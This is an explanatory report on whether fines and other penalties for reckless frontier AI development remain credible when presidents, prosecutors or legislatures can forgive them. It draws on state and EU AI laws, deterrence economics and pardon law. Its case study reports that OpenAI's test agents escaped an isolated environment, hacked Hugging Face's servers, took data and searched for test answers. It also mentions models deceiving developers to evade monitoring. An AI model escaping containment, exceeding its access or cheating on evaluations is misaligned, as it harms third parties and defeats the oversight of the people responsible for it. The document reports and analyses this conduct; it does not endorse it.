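# Whether penalties for reckless AI development would be credible under political clemency

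## What penalties AI developers face and who can lift them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states passed laws that require these companies to plan for catastrophic accidents and report serious incidents, with fines for those that do not. A fine deters a company only if the company expects to pay it. In the United States, a president can pardon federal crimes, prosecutors can settle or drop cases, and legislatures can soften a law before anyone has enforced it. Strictly speaking, clemency is only the power of a president or governor to forgive an offence or reduce its punishment, but a developer weighing a risk also has reason to consider settlements, dropped cases and softened laws.

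### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one.) According to OpenAI (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and was running the tests in an environment meant to be cut off from the open internet. The agents got out and, without any human directing them to, reached Hugging Face and searched its systems for the answers to the test. In a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and reported that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken some private data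 and credentials.

By December, a civil lawsuit was the clearest route to a penalty. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from those he calls risky. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, two broad statutes that were not written for AI. Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of stonewalling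 his subpoenas. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Was it reckless?

Criminal law grades blame by a person's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, an American Law Institute template that many states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is negligent instead.

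The published facts support either reading. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity disabled part of the company's research infrastructure. The security team closed the routes it knew about, testing resumed, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. That sequence looks bad for the company, but OpenAI also reports that the leaders who handled the July response did not see the significance of what the first team had observed. If so, the warning had not reached the people who decided to continue. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's. Other courts have been wary of doing that for crimes that depend on intent.

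Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would be reckless and missing them would be negligent, but the state does not have to prove either for an unfair competition claim. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, whereas OpenAI wrote in August that an alert from its own monitoring had started its investigation on 19 July.

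The word "unjustifiable" also matters. OpenAI defends the tests by arguing that a developer has to find out what a model can do before it can choose the right safeguards, and that a test with every safeguard switched on would not reveal this. This is a fair argument for running such tests, but a weaker one for running them in an environment that had already failed. A court would have to focus, more or less, on the decision to use that environment.

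No federal statute makes reckless AI development a crime. The closest is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, but it fits badly. One provision punishes a person who recklessly damages a computer, but only if that person first gained access intentionally and without authorization. According to published accounts, nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Congress has gone further in other industries. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, even negligently discharging a pollutant into a river can be a federal misdemeanor.

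### The rules in force

The laws written specifically for frontier developers impose civil penalties, mostly for failing to publish, to report, or to follow their own plans.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish reports on new models; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | State attorney general only | 1 January 2026 |
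| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; file a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure | State attorney general; a state oversight office for disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure | State attorney general; the state emergency management agency for disclosures | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
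| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

Only the penalty in the first row was enforceable when the agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) has the penalty clause, which penalizes a developer for not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, not reporting an incident, or not following its own framework.

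The duty to report may not cover a case like this one, because the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces), counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, including harm from a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The remaining category is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the state would argue that deceiving OpenAI fell outside the test's design, while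 the company would argue that a hacking test is meant to elicit clever evasion.

The framework clause looks more promising for a prosecutor. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and failing to comply with the framework is a violation even if nobody is hurt. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, SB 53 would apply, and the state could also pursue the breach under the unfair competition law, which covers any "unlawful" business practice. The total penalty is hard to predict because the penalty clause doesn't say how to count violations, so one badly run testing programme might count as one violation or dozens.

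In an earlier dispute over the same law, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 with a new model release, some six weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied the accusation. The group could not sue for the penalty because only the attorney general can seek it.

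New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A 2026 amendment cut both maximums by 90 percent and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* records. The current maximums are in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, which also rules out private lawsuits under the Act, and the daily fine for disclosure failures is in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The amendment thus reduced the penalties before the state could collect any of them, without a pardon or settlement. Whether even the original penalties would have mattered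 to companies of this size depends on what they earn.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits. The act copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gap over loss of control. The duties to write a framework and hire an auditor start only in 2028. Until then, the attorney general can act mainly on unreported incidents, missing documents and misleading statements.

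Europe's rules have the largest maximum fine because it rises with the company's size. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine under Article 101 of the AI Act began a year later, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Act also may not fully cover the intrusion, because it regulates models that a company places on the European market and largely exempts research and testing before that point. OpenAI described the model most responsible as an internal research prototype never intended for release, although a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

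### Federal law in December 2026

In early December 2026 the United States had no federal statute on frontier AI safety. The most developed proposal was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One of the four, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that week's incident was the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", as quoted in Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

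The bill's ordinary civil penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost a developer $30 million, where SB 53 might impose $1 million. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident without requiring death or injury. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would license private bodies to assess the largest developers, give state attorneys general a role in enforcement, and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. Willfully violating such an order would be a crime, the only criminal offence the summary mentions.

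In exchange, the bill's preemption clause would let federal law displace state law on the same subject. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. The bill would leave generally applicable laws in place. California's suit over the Hugging Face incident rests on laws of that kind, so the bill would probably not end it.

The Senate has been slower. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been negotiating a bill, but their talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

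In the meantime, the country has a voluntary accord from late September, which President Trump called "morally binding". Breaking the accord carries no statutory penalty, but a company might still face a deception claim if it had told the public that it was complying. Bonta is making such a claim about OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models in secure conditions.

### Two distinctions that decide who can forgive

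In a criminal case, prosecutors charge a person or company with an offence and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind. A convicted person can go to prison, and a convicted company can be fined, put on probation and ordered to pay restitution to victims. In a civil penalty case, the government sues for money without alleging a crime. It generally has to show only that its version is more likely than not, often without proving intent, and nobody goes to prison. The penalties in the table above are all civil, so they are easier to win than a conviction. They are also largely outside the pardon power, because pardons are for criminal offences.

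Who can grant clemency also depends on whether the crime is federal or state. Article II of the Constitution lets the president pardon "Offences against the United States", which means federal crimes. States write their own criminal codes, and if an act breaks both federal and state law, each government may prosecute. A state can prosecute without an AI statute. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty in a California county court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment started. If a reckless AI test killed people in California, a local prosecutor could bring the same charge, and no president could pardon it. The governor could pardon it, but only after conviction, as in New York and Illinois.

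### Who can forgive what

| Who | What they can forgive | What is out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| President | Federal crimes, by pardon or commutation, with legal limits on recovering money already paid; federal civil cases, indirectly, through the officials the president appoints | State crimes, state civil penalties, EU fines |
| Governor | Crimes under the law of the governor's own state | Federal crimes and those of other states |
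| Prosecutor, including a state attorney general | Any case in that office's hands, by declining, dropping or settling it | Cases that belong to another government's prosecutors |
| Agency | Its own civil penalties, by not investigating, settling or asking for less | Criminal charges; suits by other enforcers |
| Court | A penalty in a case before it, by dismissing the case, setting a low sum or reversing on appeal | Cases that nobody brings |
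| Legislature | Future penalties under its own laws, by repeal, delay or lower maximums; in Congress's case, state penalties too, by preemption | For a state legislature, federal law and the laws of other states |

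## What makes a threatened penalty credible

A penalty is credible if a company expects the government to impose it, collect it and leave it in place. Credibility differs from severity, which is the size of the penalty, and from certainty, which in research on crime usually means the chance that the authorities will catch and sanction an offender. A small parking fine is credible on a well-patrolled street, while a ruinous fine is not credible if everyone expects the next attorney general to settle it for a tenth of its value. Credibility also does not depend on fairness. A government can credibly threaten a penalty that nobody deserves, and it can forgive an offence for good reasons and still lead other companies to expect the same treatment.

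In practice, forgiveness can be hard to tell apart from a smaller penalty. New York's amendment to its RAISE Act made the law less severe, but the original maximum fines were never credible to any developer that had seen the change coming.

### The expected penalty

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of his 1968 essay. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in what they stand to gain or lose. What they stand to lose depends mainly on the probability of conviction and the punishment that follows.

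The model ends at conviction. Extending it to clemency takes one more term:

Expected penalty = p × (1 − f) × F

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch and sanction the company, and F is the size of the penalty. The forgiveness probability, f, is the company's estimate of the chance that someone will then pardon the offence, drop the case, settle it for little or fail to collect. (Becker's equations use f for the punishment.) If the company is sure it can settle for half the penalty, its expected penalty is the same as if it had an even chance of paying nothing.

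Suppose a developer can gain $200 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests that the law requires. The penalty is $500 million, and the chance of a sanction is 60%. With no chance of forgiveness, the expected penalty is $300 million, and a company that cares only about money will finish the tests. If the company sees an even chance of forgiveness, the expected penalty falls to $150 million and early release becomes profitable, even though the statute and the investigators are the same.

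The company is indifferent when f equals 1 − G/(p × F), where G is the gain. Here that comes to 1 − 200/300, or one third. If f stays at one half, the legislature would have to raise the penalty to about $667 million to make the expected penalty equal the gain.

| Penalty (F) | Forgiveness probability (f) | Expected penalty, with p = 0.6 | Does it deter a $200 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0 | $300 million | Yes |
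| $500 million | 1/3 | $200 million | Break-even |
| $500 million | 0.5 | $150 million | No |
| $667 million | 0.5 | $200 million | Break-even |
| $667 million | 0.6 | $160 million | No |

The $500 million figure is only an illustration. California's SB 53 allows fines of $1 million per violation, and the EU's fine of 3 percent of annual sales would reach $500 million only for a company with sales of at least about $17 billion. When the expected fine is smaller than what a company gains by breaking the rule, the company still comes out ahead on average by breaking it.

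The probability of forgiveness, f, can reach one third even if no official is especially lenient. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new attorney general drops the case, a 15 percent chance that an agency settles for almost nothing, and a 10 percent chance that the legislature cancels the penalty first. If these chances are independent, the penalty has a 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 61 percent, chance of surviving all three. That makes f about 39 percent, which is enough to make early release worthwhile. If the same friendly administration is behind all three events, they will tend to happen together, and f will be somewhat lower. A second enforcer whom those officials do not control would raise the expected penalty.

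Delay also weakens a penalty. If a company discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a $500 million penalty due in five years is equivalent to about $310 million today. Multiplied by 0.6, that is about $186 million, so the delay alone would make early release profitable. Any five-year period also includes at least one presidential election.

### Why a larger penalty may not help

Raising the penalty is the obvious response to forgiveness, but it may not work, because f may depend on F. A similar problem arises with uncertain punishments. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker points out that this holds if the probability of punishment is fixed, but often fails if policy can change both the probability and the severity.

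A company facing a $500 million penalty would sensibly pay up to $50 million to raise its chance of forgiveness, f, by ten percentage points. At $5 billion, the same ten points are worth $500 million. The money can go to lawyers, public relations, political donations or clemency lobbyists. A very large penalty also gives employees and investors a reason to plead for the company, and gives officials a respectable reason to listen. In the table, a rise in f from 0.5 to 0.6 cancels most of the benefit of the larger fine. A larger fine can even lower the expected penalty. If raising F from $500 million to $600 million adds ten points to f, the expected penalty falls from $150 million to $144 million.

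Money spent on winning forgiveness is also a cost of breaking the rule, which limits this argument. Suppose the company spends $50 million to get an even chance of forgiveness each time the authorities sanction it. Its expected cost is then 0.6 × ($250 million + $50 million), or $180 million, up from $150 million without that spending but still less than the gain. A sensible company will never spend more on forgiveness than it expects to save.

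Severe penalties can also weaken enforcement at an earlier stage. Becker notes that judges or juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high, which makes a larger penalty harder to impose. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, many lesser crimes were punishable by death, but the authorities seldom carried out the penalty.

Becker's model supports the long-held view among people with experience of the courts that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising the punishment by the same proportion, but only for offenders who like risk. Severity matters more to those who dislike risk, and the two matter equally to those who are neutral. Forgiveness lowers the chance of paying, so a company that likes risk would respond to it more strongly than to an equivalent cut in the fine, and the $667 million penalty would not be enough to deter it. A developer betting everything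 on being first may well behave this way, especially if the harm it could cause is larger than its assets, because it can't lose more than it has.

### Why a government may forgive after threatening

Even a government that means its threat may later have good reason to drop it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice available given what has already happened, and if everyone expects later choices to follow the same principle. They show that such a policy can produce worse results, by society's own standards, than a rule the government fixes in advance and keeps.

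In their two-period model, what people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. In the second period, the policymaker takes that behaviour as given and chooses the best policy from there. This ignores the effect that the expected policy had on the behaviour. The omission is harmless only if expectations did not affect what people did, or if the change in their behaviour did not matter to society.

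"Rules Rather than Discretion", a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are up, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Releasing an AI model early can create a similar problem. Once hospitals and government departments depend on the model, punishing its developer severely may harm them too, and a developer that foresees this has less reason to delay the release.

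Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers in such cases need not be stupid or evil. Likewise, forgiveness can weaken a threat without the corruption that critics often look for. They also argue that a change of administration immediately alters people's expectations, and so their decisions. A developer may therefore revise f after an election, before the first pardon or dropped case, provided that the new government's preferences are at least partly predictable.

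### How institutions can bind a government

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) write that a ruler can make a promise believable either by building a record of keeping to the rules or by accepting constraints that leave no room for breaking them. They think the first has seldom worked for long, because rulers sooner or later run short of money.

In seventeenth-century England, the Stuart kings sold something close to clemency. The Crown offered "dispensations", which let a named person ignore a particular law, and often threatened at the same time to enforce long-forgotten regulations. It also dismissed judges who ruled against it and forced its subjects to lend it money. A loan of £111,891 in 1604–5 was nominally for one year, yet the Crown still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609.

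After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. Judges could lose their posts only through a criminal conviction or a decision of both houses. Over the next nine years government borrowing rose more than tenfold, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now believed the state's promises. North and Weingast think the arrangement lasted partly because Parliament had already removed two kings and could threaten to remove another. Parliament also voted enough tax that the Crown had less reason to break its word.

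Historians dispute how much of this was due to 1688. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' arguments that the most important reforms came earlier and that interest rates on government debt did not improve sharply afterwards. It then defends a different set of constitutional reforms. In *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, Stasavage (2002) accepts that giving more people a veto can make promises more believable, but argues that this effect depends on partisan interests in the society.

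This last point is a serious problem for AI penalties. In 1689 the people whom a broken promise would hurt were wealthy and represented in Parliament. The people who stand to lose when a government forgives a reckless developer are mostly victims of future accidents, who do not yet know they will be harmed, while the developer knows exactly what it stands to gain. A veto over forgiveness therefore helps only if the person holding it wants the penalty to stand.

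Kydland and Prescott suggest rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and a slow process for changing those rules. Their example is economic rules that take effect two years after Congress passes them. A similar delay for AI laws would stop a new Congress from immediately softening a penalty, but it would not stop a prosecutor from dropping a case or a president from issuing a pardon. Kydland and Prescott also allow exceptions for emergencies, and a government that wanted to rescue a leading AI company would probably say it faced one.

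### A national champion in a race

The hardest case is a national champion, a company whose success its government treats as a national interest. Suppose the champion releases a model early and breaks the law, while a foreign rival is only months behind. The government's best policy before the release was to threaten a penalty, but imposing a severe one afterwards might let the rival take the lead.

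Let C be what the penalty would cost the government now, D the value of the future deterrence it would lose by forgiving, and δ the weight, from 0 to 1, that it puts on the future. Punishing makes sense only if δ × D is larger than C. If C is $100 million and D is $150 million, a government with a δ of 0.8 will punish, because δ × D is $120 million, while one with a δ of 0.5 will forgive, because δ × D is $75 million.

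A race can raise C by making the champion harder to replace, and it can also lower δ. North and Weingast observe that when war threatened a ruler's survival, the ruler cared much less about the future, and a record of keeping promises no longer offered much protection. The comparison with AI depends on whether officials see the race as a matter of survival. If they do, the threat of a penalty is likely to be weakest when the company has most reason to hurry.

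But a race can also raise D. If the government forgives one reckless release, every other domestic developer will expect the same treatment, and their next accident could set the country back further than a fine would. A milder penalty may also be more believable, because a fine that the champion can afford leaves its models running, whereas an order to shut them down directly helps the rival. And a country with several leading developers can punish one of them and still compete through the others. California's suit against OpenAI shows that at least one government is willing to challenge a leading developer, although a state attorney general is not responsible for national security as a president is.

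The example of England after 1688 suggests reducing the government's motive to forgive as well as its power to forgive. For AI, this would mean choosing penalties that hurt the company's owners or managers without taking useful systems away from the public.

### Evidence from pardons and amnesties

In July 2006 Italy's parliament passed a collective pardon to relieve its overcrowded prisons. It took three years off the sentences of most people who had offended before 2 May of that year, and the prison population fell from 60,710 to 38,847 overnight. But anyone who committed a serious enough crime within five years would serve the forgiven time on top of the new sentence.

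*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) used this condition as a natural experiment. Two people with the same original sentence could have different amounts of time left because they had entered prison on different dates, so one might face an extra year for any new crime and the other an extra two years. The study followed 20,950 former prisoners for seven months, during which 11.5 percent returned to prison. Each additional month of forgiven time lowered the probability of returning to prison by 0.16 percentage points. The paper estimates from this that a 25 percent longer expected sentence would cut reoffending by about 18 percent.

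The result is good evidence that people respond to a threatened penalty, but only indirect evidence about forgiveness. The pardon covered only crimes committed before 2 May, a cut-off that parliament announced when it began debating the bill, so nobody could offend in the hope of benefiting from it. The former prisoners differed in F, not in f. Because the two terms are multiplied in the formula, someone who responds to one should also respond to the other, but that is an inference from the model. The estimate also combines the effect of a longer future sentence with the effect of having served less time, and it relies on the assumption that the second effect is zero. People with original sentences of more than 69 months showed little or no response.

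Italy's constitution makes such pardons difficult, since two thirds of each chamber must approve every article. Prison overcrowding had been a public controversy since 2000, but parliament did not pass the pardon until 2006, so the rule slowed forgiveness without preventing it. Elections may offer another check. *The Political Cost of Being Soft on Crime* (Drago, Galbiati and Sobbrio, 2020) found that Italian voters held politicians to account for the pardon's observed effects. That check is weaker when a president cannot run again or when the harm from forgiveness takes years to appear.

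Tax amnesties are a closer match, because they forgive money that people and companies owe. The usual worry about them is the one that f describes. *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy* (Leonard and Zeckhauser) warns that an amnesty may reduce compliance by making another seem likely. *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues* (Alm and Beck, 1990) also finds that an amnesty can reduce compliance if taxpayers expect a later one with lax enforcement, but can increase it if they expect tougher enforcement to follow. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990), compliance was higher after an amnesty combined with tougher enforcement than after tougher enforcement alone.

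The best test of expectations comes from the Dominican Republic, which in 2020 let taxpayers clear known debts by paying 70 percent of them. For *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (2023), Gil, Holz and colleagues worked with the tax authority to randomly assign about 125,000 debtors, including more than 56,000 firms, to five groups. One group received no message and another a plain reminder. The other three received the reminder plus an appeal to help the country, a warning about prison, or, to try to lower f, a statement that this was their "last chance" and that no similar discount would follow.

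Every message made people more likely to pay. Only the prison warning raised the average amount, but large taxpayers also responded substantially to the "last chance" message. The most effective message raised payments of known debt by 25 percent and of previously hidden debt by 48 percent. Firms reacted more strongly than individuals. The government had already held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012, so some taxpayers may not have believed that this one was the last. If so, the experiment understates the effect of a believable promise to end amnesties.

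This experiment did not support the fear that amnesties encourage later evasion. Gil and colleagues found no change in tax compliance the following year, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. They also compared people who had received different messages about the same amnesty, so a comparison with a country that held no amnesty might give a different result.

### Evidence from companies

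In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) combined studies of how laws, punishments and regulation affect corporate crime. Punishments tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to find that an intervention worked, which is a reason to distrust the more encouraging results.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. Among single approaches, only regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, significantly deterred companies, and even this result varied with the type of study. Combinations of approaches worked more consistently for both companies and individuals. This fits the view that companies respond more to repeated inspections than to large statutory penalties, although the review did not measure the effect of forgiving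 penalties. An evidence map by 3ie, an organization that promotes impact evaluation, gives the review a "low" confidence rating. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016), a response to the review, praises its diligence but notes the limits of the studies behind most of its tests. The 3ie map lists an update to the review as ongoing, and *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out the plan for it.

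The business pardons of 2025 offer a more direct test. A researcher could compare companies that had reason to expect similar treatment with companies that did not, before and after the pardons. It would be hard to separate f from p, because an administration that pardons more business offenders may also investigate fewer of them.

None of these numbers carries over directly to AI companies. In some respects, a frontier developer should be more sensitive to f than an Italian prisoner or a Dominican shopkeeper. Its lawyers can estimate the odds of forgiveness, and its lobbyists can improve them. A large developer can also ask for forgiveness for itself, while a taxpayer has to wait for a general amnesty. The stronger response of firms in the Dominican Republic is consistent with this.

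Other differences weaken the comparison. Tax debtors know what they owe, but a developer taking a risk usually hopes there will be no accident and no penalty to forgive. If its managers have convinced themselves that an accident is very unlikely, they may barely think about what would follow one. The managers who decide to release a model may also not be the people who would pay the fine. The studies support the claim that expected penalties and amnesties affect behaviour, but they don't show how large the effect would be for a handful of very rich companies in a race.

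### The case for mercy

A government that never forgave an offence would also make mistakes. In Becker's model, the government aims to minimize the total loss to society from offences and enforcement, which usually means tolerating some offences. If conviction were certain, the ideal fine would equal the harm that one more offence causes plus the cost of catching the offender. A much larger fine would discourage activities that do more good than harm.

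If companies faced ruinous penalties for any accident while testing a model's hacking skills, some would plausibly run fewer such tests and know less about what their models can do. A law's wording can also produce a penalty that its drafters never intended. If a prosecutor could count one bad testing programme as dozens of violations of SB 53 but chose not to, that leniency would probably be right.

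Clemency can even strengthen deterrence if it goes to companies that were wrongly penalized. Deterrence depends on how much more a developer expects to pay in penalties if it breaks the rule than if it complies. Suppose that courts wrongly penalize compliant developers a quarter of the time. In the example above, breaking the rule then adds only 0.35 to the chance of a $500 million penalty, and the expected difference of $175 million no longer outweighs the $200 million gain. Cancelling only the mistaken penalties restores the full $300 million difference. Forgiving half of all penalties, whether deserved or not, would cut the difference to $87.5 million.

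Leniency can also reveal hidden incidents, much as the Dominican amnesty revealed hidden debts. Suppose a developer that breaks the rule and doesn't report it faces an expected penalty of $300 million. If the law sets the penalty at $299 million for any company that reports its own breach, reporting is cheaper. The deterrent hardly changes, and the regulator learns about every breach. But the offer works only if the expected penalty for not reporting stays above $299 million. If the company sees an even chance of being forgiven anyway, that expected penalty falls to $150 million, and the company has no reason to report.

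## What a presidential pardon can cancel, and how business pardons have been used

A president can forgive a federal crime without the approval of Congress, the courts or the prosecutors who brought the case. The limits on that power come from one clause of the Constitution and a few Supreme Court decisions, most of them from the nineteenth century. To estimate an AI developer's chance of clemency, its lawyers would look first at those limits and then at who has received clemency recently.

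### Which offences a president can forgive

Article II lets the president pardon "Offences against the United States" or postpone the punishment for them, but a pardon cannot undo an impeachment. The Heritage Foundation's *The Pardon Clause* explains that this power includes shortening sentences, cancelling fines and returning forfeited property. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 rejected proposals to require the Senate's consent to pardons and to exclude treason. Courts seldom hear challenges to clemency, because under settled precedent a third party has no standing to bring one.

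The leading case on timing is *Ex parte Garland* (1866). Augustus Garland, an Arkansas lawyer, had served in the Confederate Congress and received a pardon from President Andrew Johnson. Congress had required lawyers in federal courts to swear that they had never supported the rebellion, which Garland could not do. The Supreme Court ruled that the pardon entitled him to practise anyway. Justice Stephen Field wrote that a president may pardon an offence "at any time after its commission", whether before charges, during the case or after conviction, and that Congress cannot limit the pardon's effect (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *How the President Grants Pardons Under the Constitution*). A president could therefore pardon a developer before any prosecutor had charged it.

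A developer could not receive a pardon before breaking the law. As the Heritage Foundation points out, forgiving a crime in advance would amount to suspending the law for one person, a power that Parliament took from the English Crown in 1689. A president could not lawfully grant the dispensations that the Stuart kings sold. An offence that continues after a pardon also creates new liability. In *A New Power?*, Messing (2016) gives the example of someone who owns an illegal wiretapping device. A pardon covers past possession, but an owner who keeps the device immediately commits a new offence. Similarly, a developer pardoned for an unlawful test would have to stop the test.

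People who expect a pardon can still treat it as permission to break the law. A commentator in the International Bar Association's *US presidency* describes how a president could have someone commit an illegal act and "guarantee them a pardon at the back end". Such a promise would not be legally binding, but the president could keep it. Messing sees no legal bar even to repeating a pardon every day, and suggests that presidents and Congress might agree to do this when a law becomes dangerous in a crisis. His examples include a banking collapse and an oil blockade. An AI race could plausibly be treated as a similar crisis. Messing expects that a president who issued daily pardons without Congress's agreement would infuriate it, so the restraint is political.

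A president cannot pardon state crimes, so Trump cannot pardon his own company, the Trump Organization, which New York convicted of tax fraud. A pardon also does not settle private claims, because an injury to a private person is not an offence against the United States. After President Ford pardoned Richard Nixon, people still sued Nixon over recorded conversations. Hugging Face could likewise sue OpenAI for damages even if a president pardoned OpenAI.

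### Fines, refunds and contempt of court

In *The Laura* (1885), a passenger sued to collect a statutory penalty from a steamboat that had carried too many people, and the Treasury Secretary cancelled the penalty under a federal statute. The Supreme Court upheld the cancellation and said the president's own power covered "fines, penalties, and forfeitures of every description". Chan Robles' *Pardons and Reprieves* notes exceptions for money already in the Treasury and money already paid to an informer.

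*Knote v. United States* (1877) established the Treasury exception. The government had confiscated and sold Knote's property during the Civil War and kept the proceeds. After President Johnson granted a general amnesty in 1868, Knote asked for the money back. The Court refused, holding that a pardon "cannot touch moneys in the treasury of the United States" unless Congress authorizes it. A pardon also does not restore property or money that has legally passed to someone else. Congress could authorize refunds, but Stras (2025) finds in *Pardoning Corporations* that it has not.

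Jason Galanis tested this limit in 2025. He had defrauded pension funds, a Native American tribe and others, and two federal judgments ordered him to pay restitution. The Department of Justice's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* lists restitution totalling about $84.8 million and records that Trump commuted his sentences on 28 March 2025. Days later, Galanis asked for the return of $2 million he had paid towards restitution. A federal court refused, according to *Pardons, Inc.*, an August 2026 staff report by House Judiciary Democrats. The victims therefore kept about 2 percent of what the courts had awarded them.

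The case shows why the date of payment matters. A president can cancel only what a company has not yet paid, so a company that appeals, asks for instalments or simply waits may still benefit from clemency. Restitution raises a further difficulty because a court orders it as part of a criminal sentence, but the money ultimately belongs to private victims. The second Trump administration has treated unpaid restitution as a debt that clemency can erase.

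A president can forgive criminal contempt of court but not civil contempt. During Prohibition, a judge jailed Philip Grossman of Chicago for selling alcohol in defiance of a court order, and President Coolidge commuted the sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the commutation in *Ex parte Grossman* (1925). According to the Court's syllabus, which Justia publishes, criminal contempt punishes disobedience in the public interest, while civil contempt protects the rights of the other party to a lawsuit.

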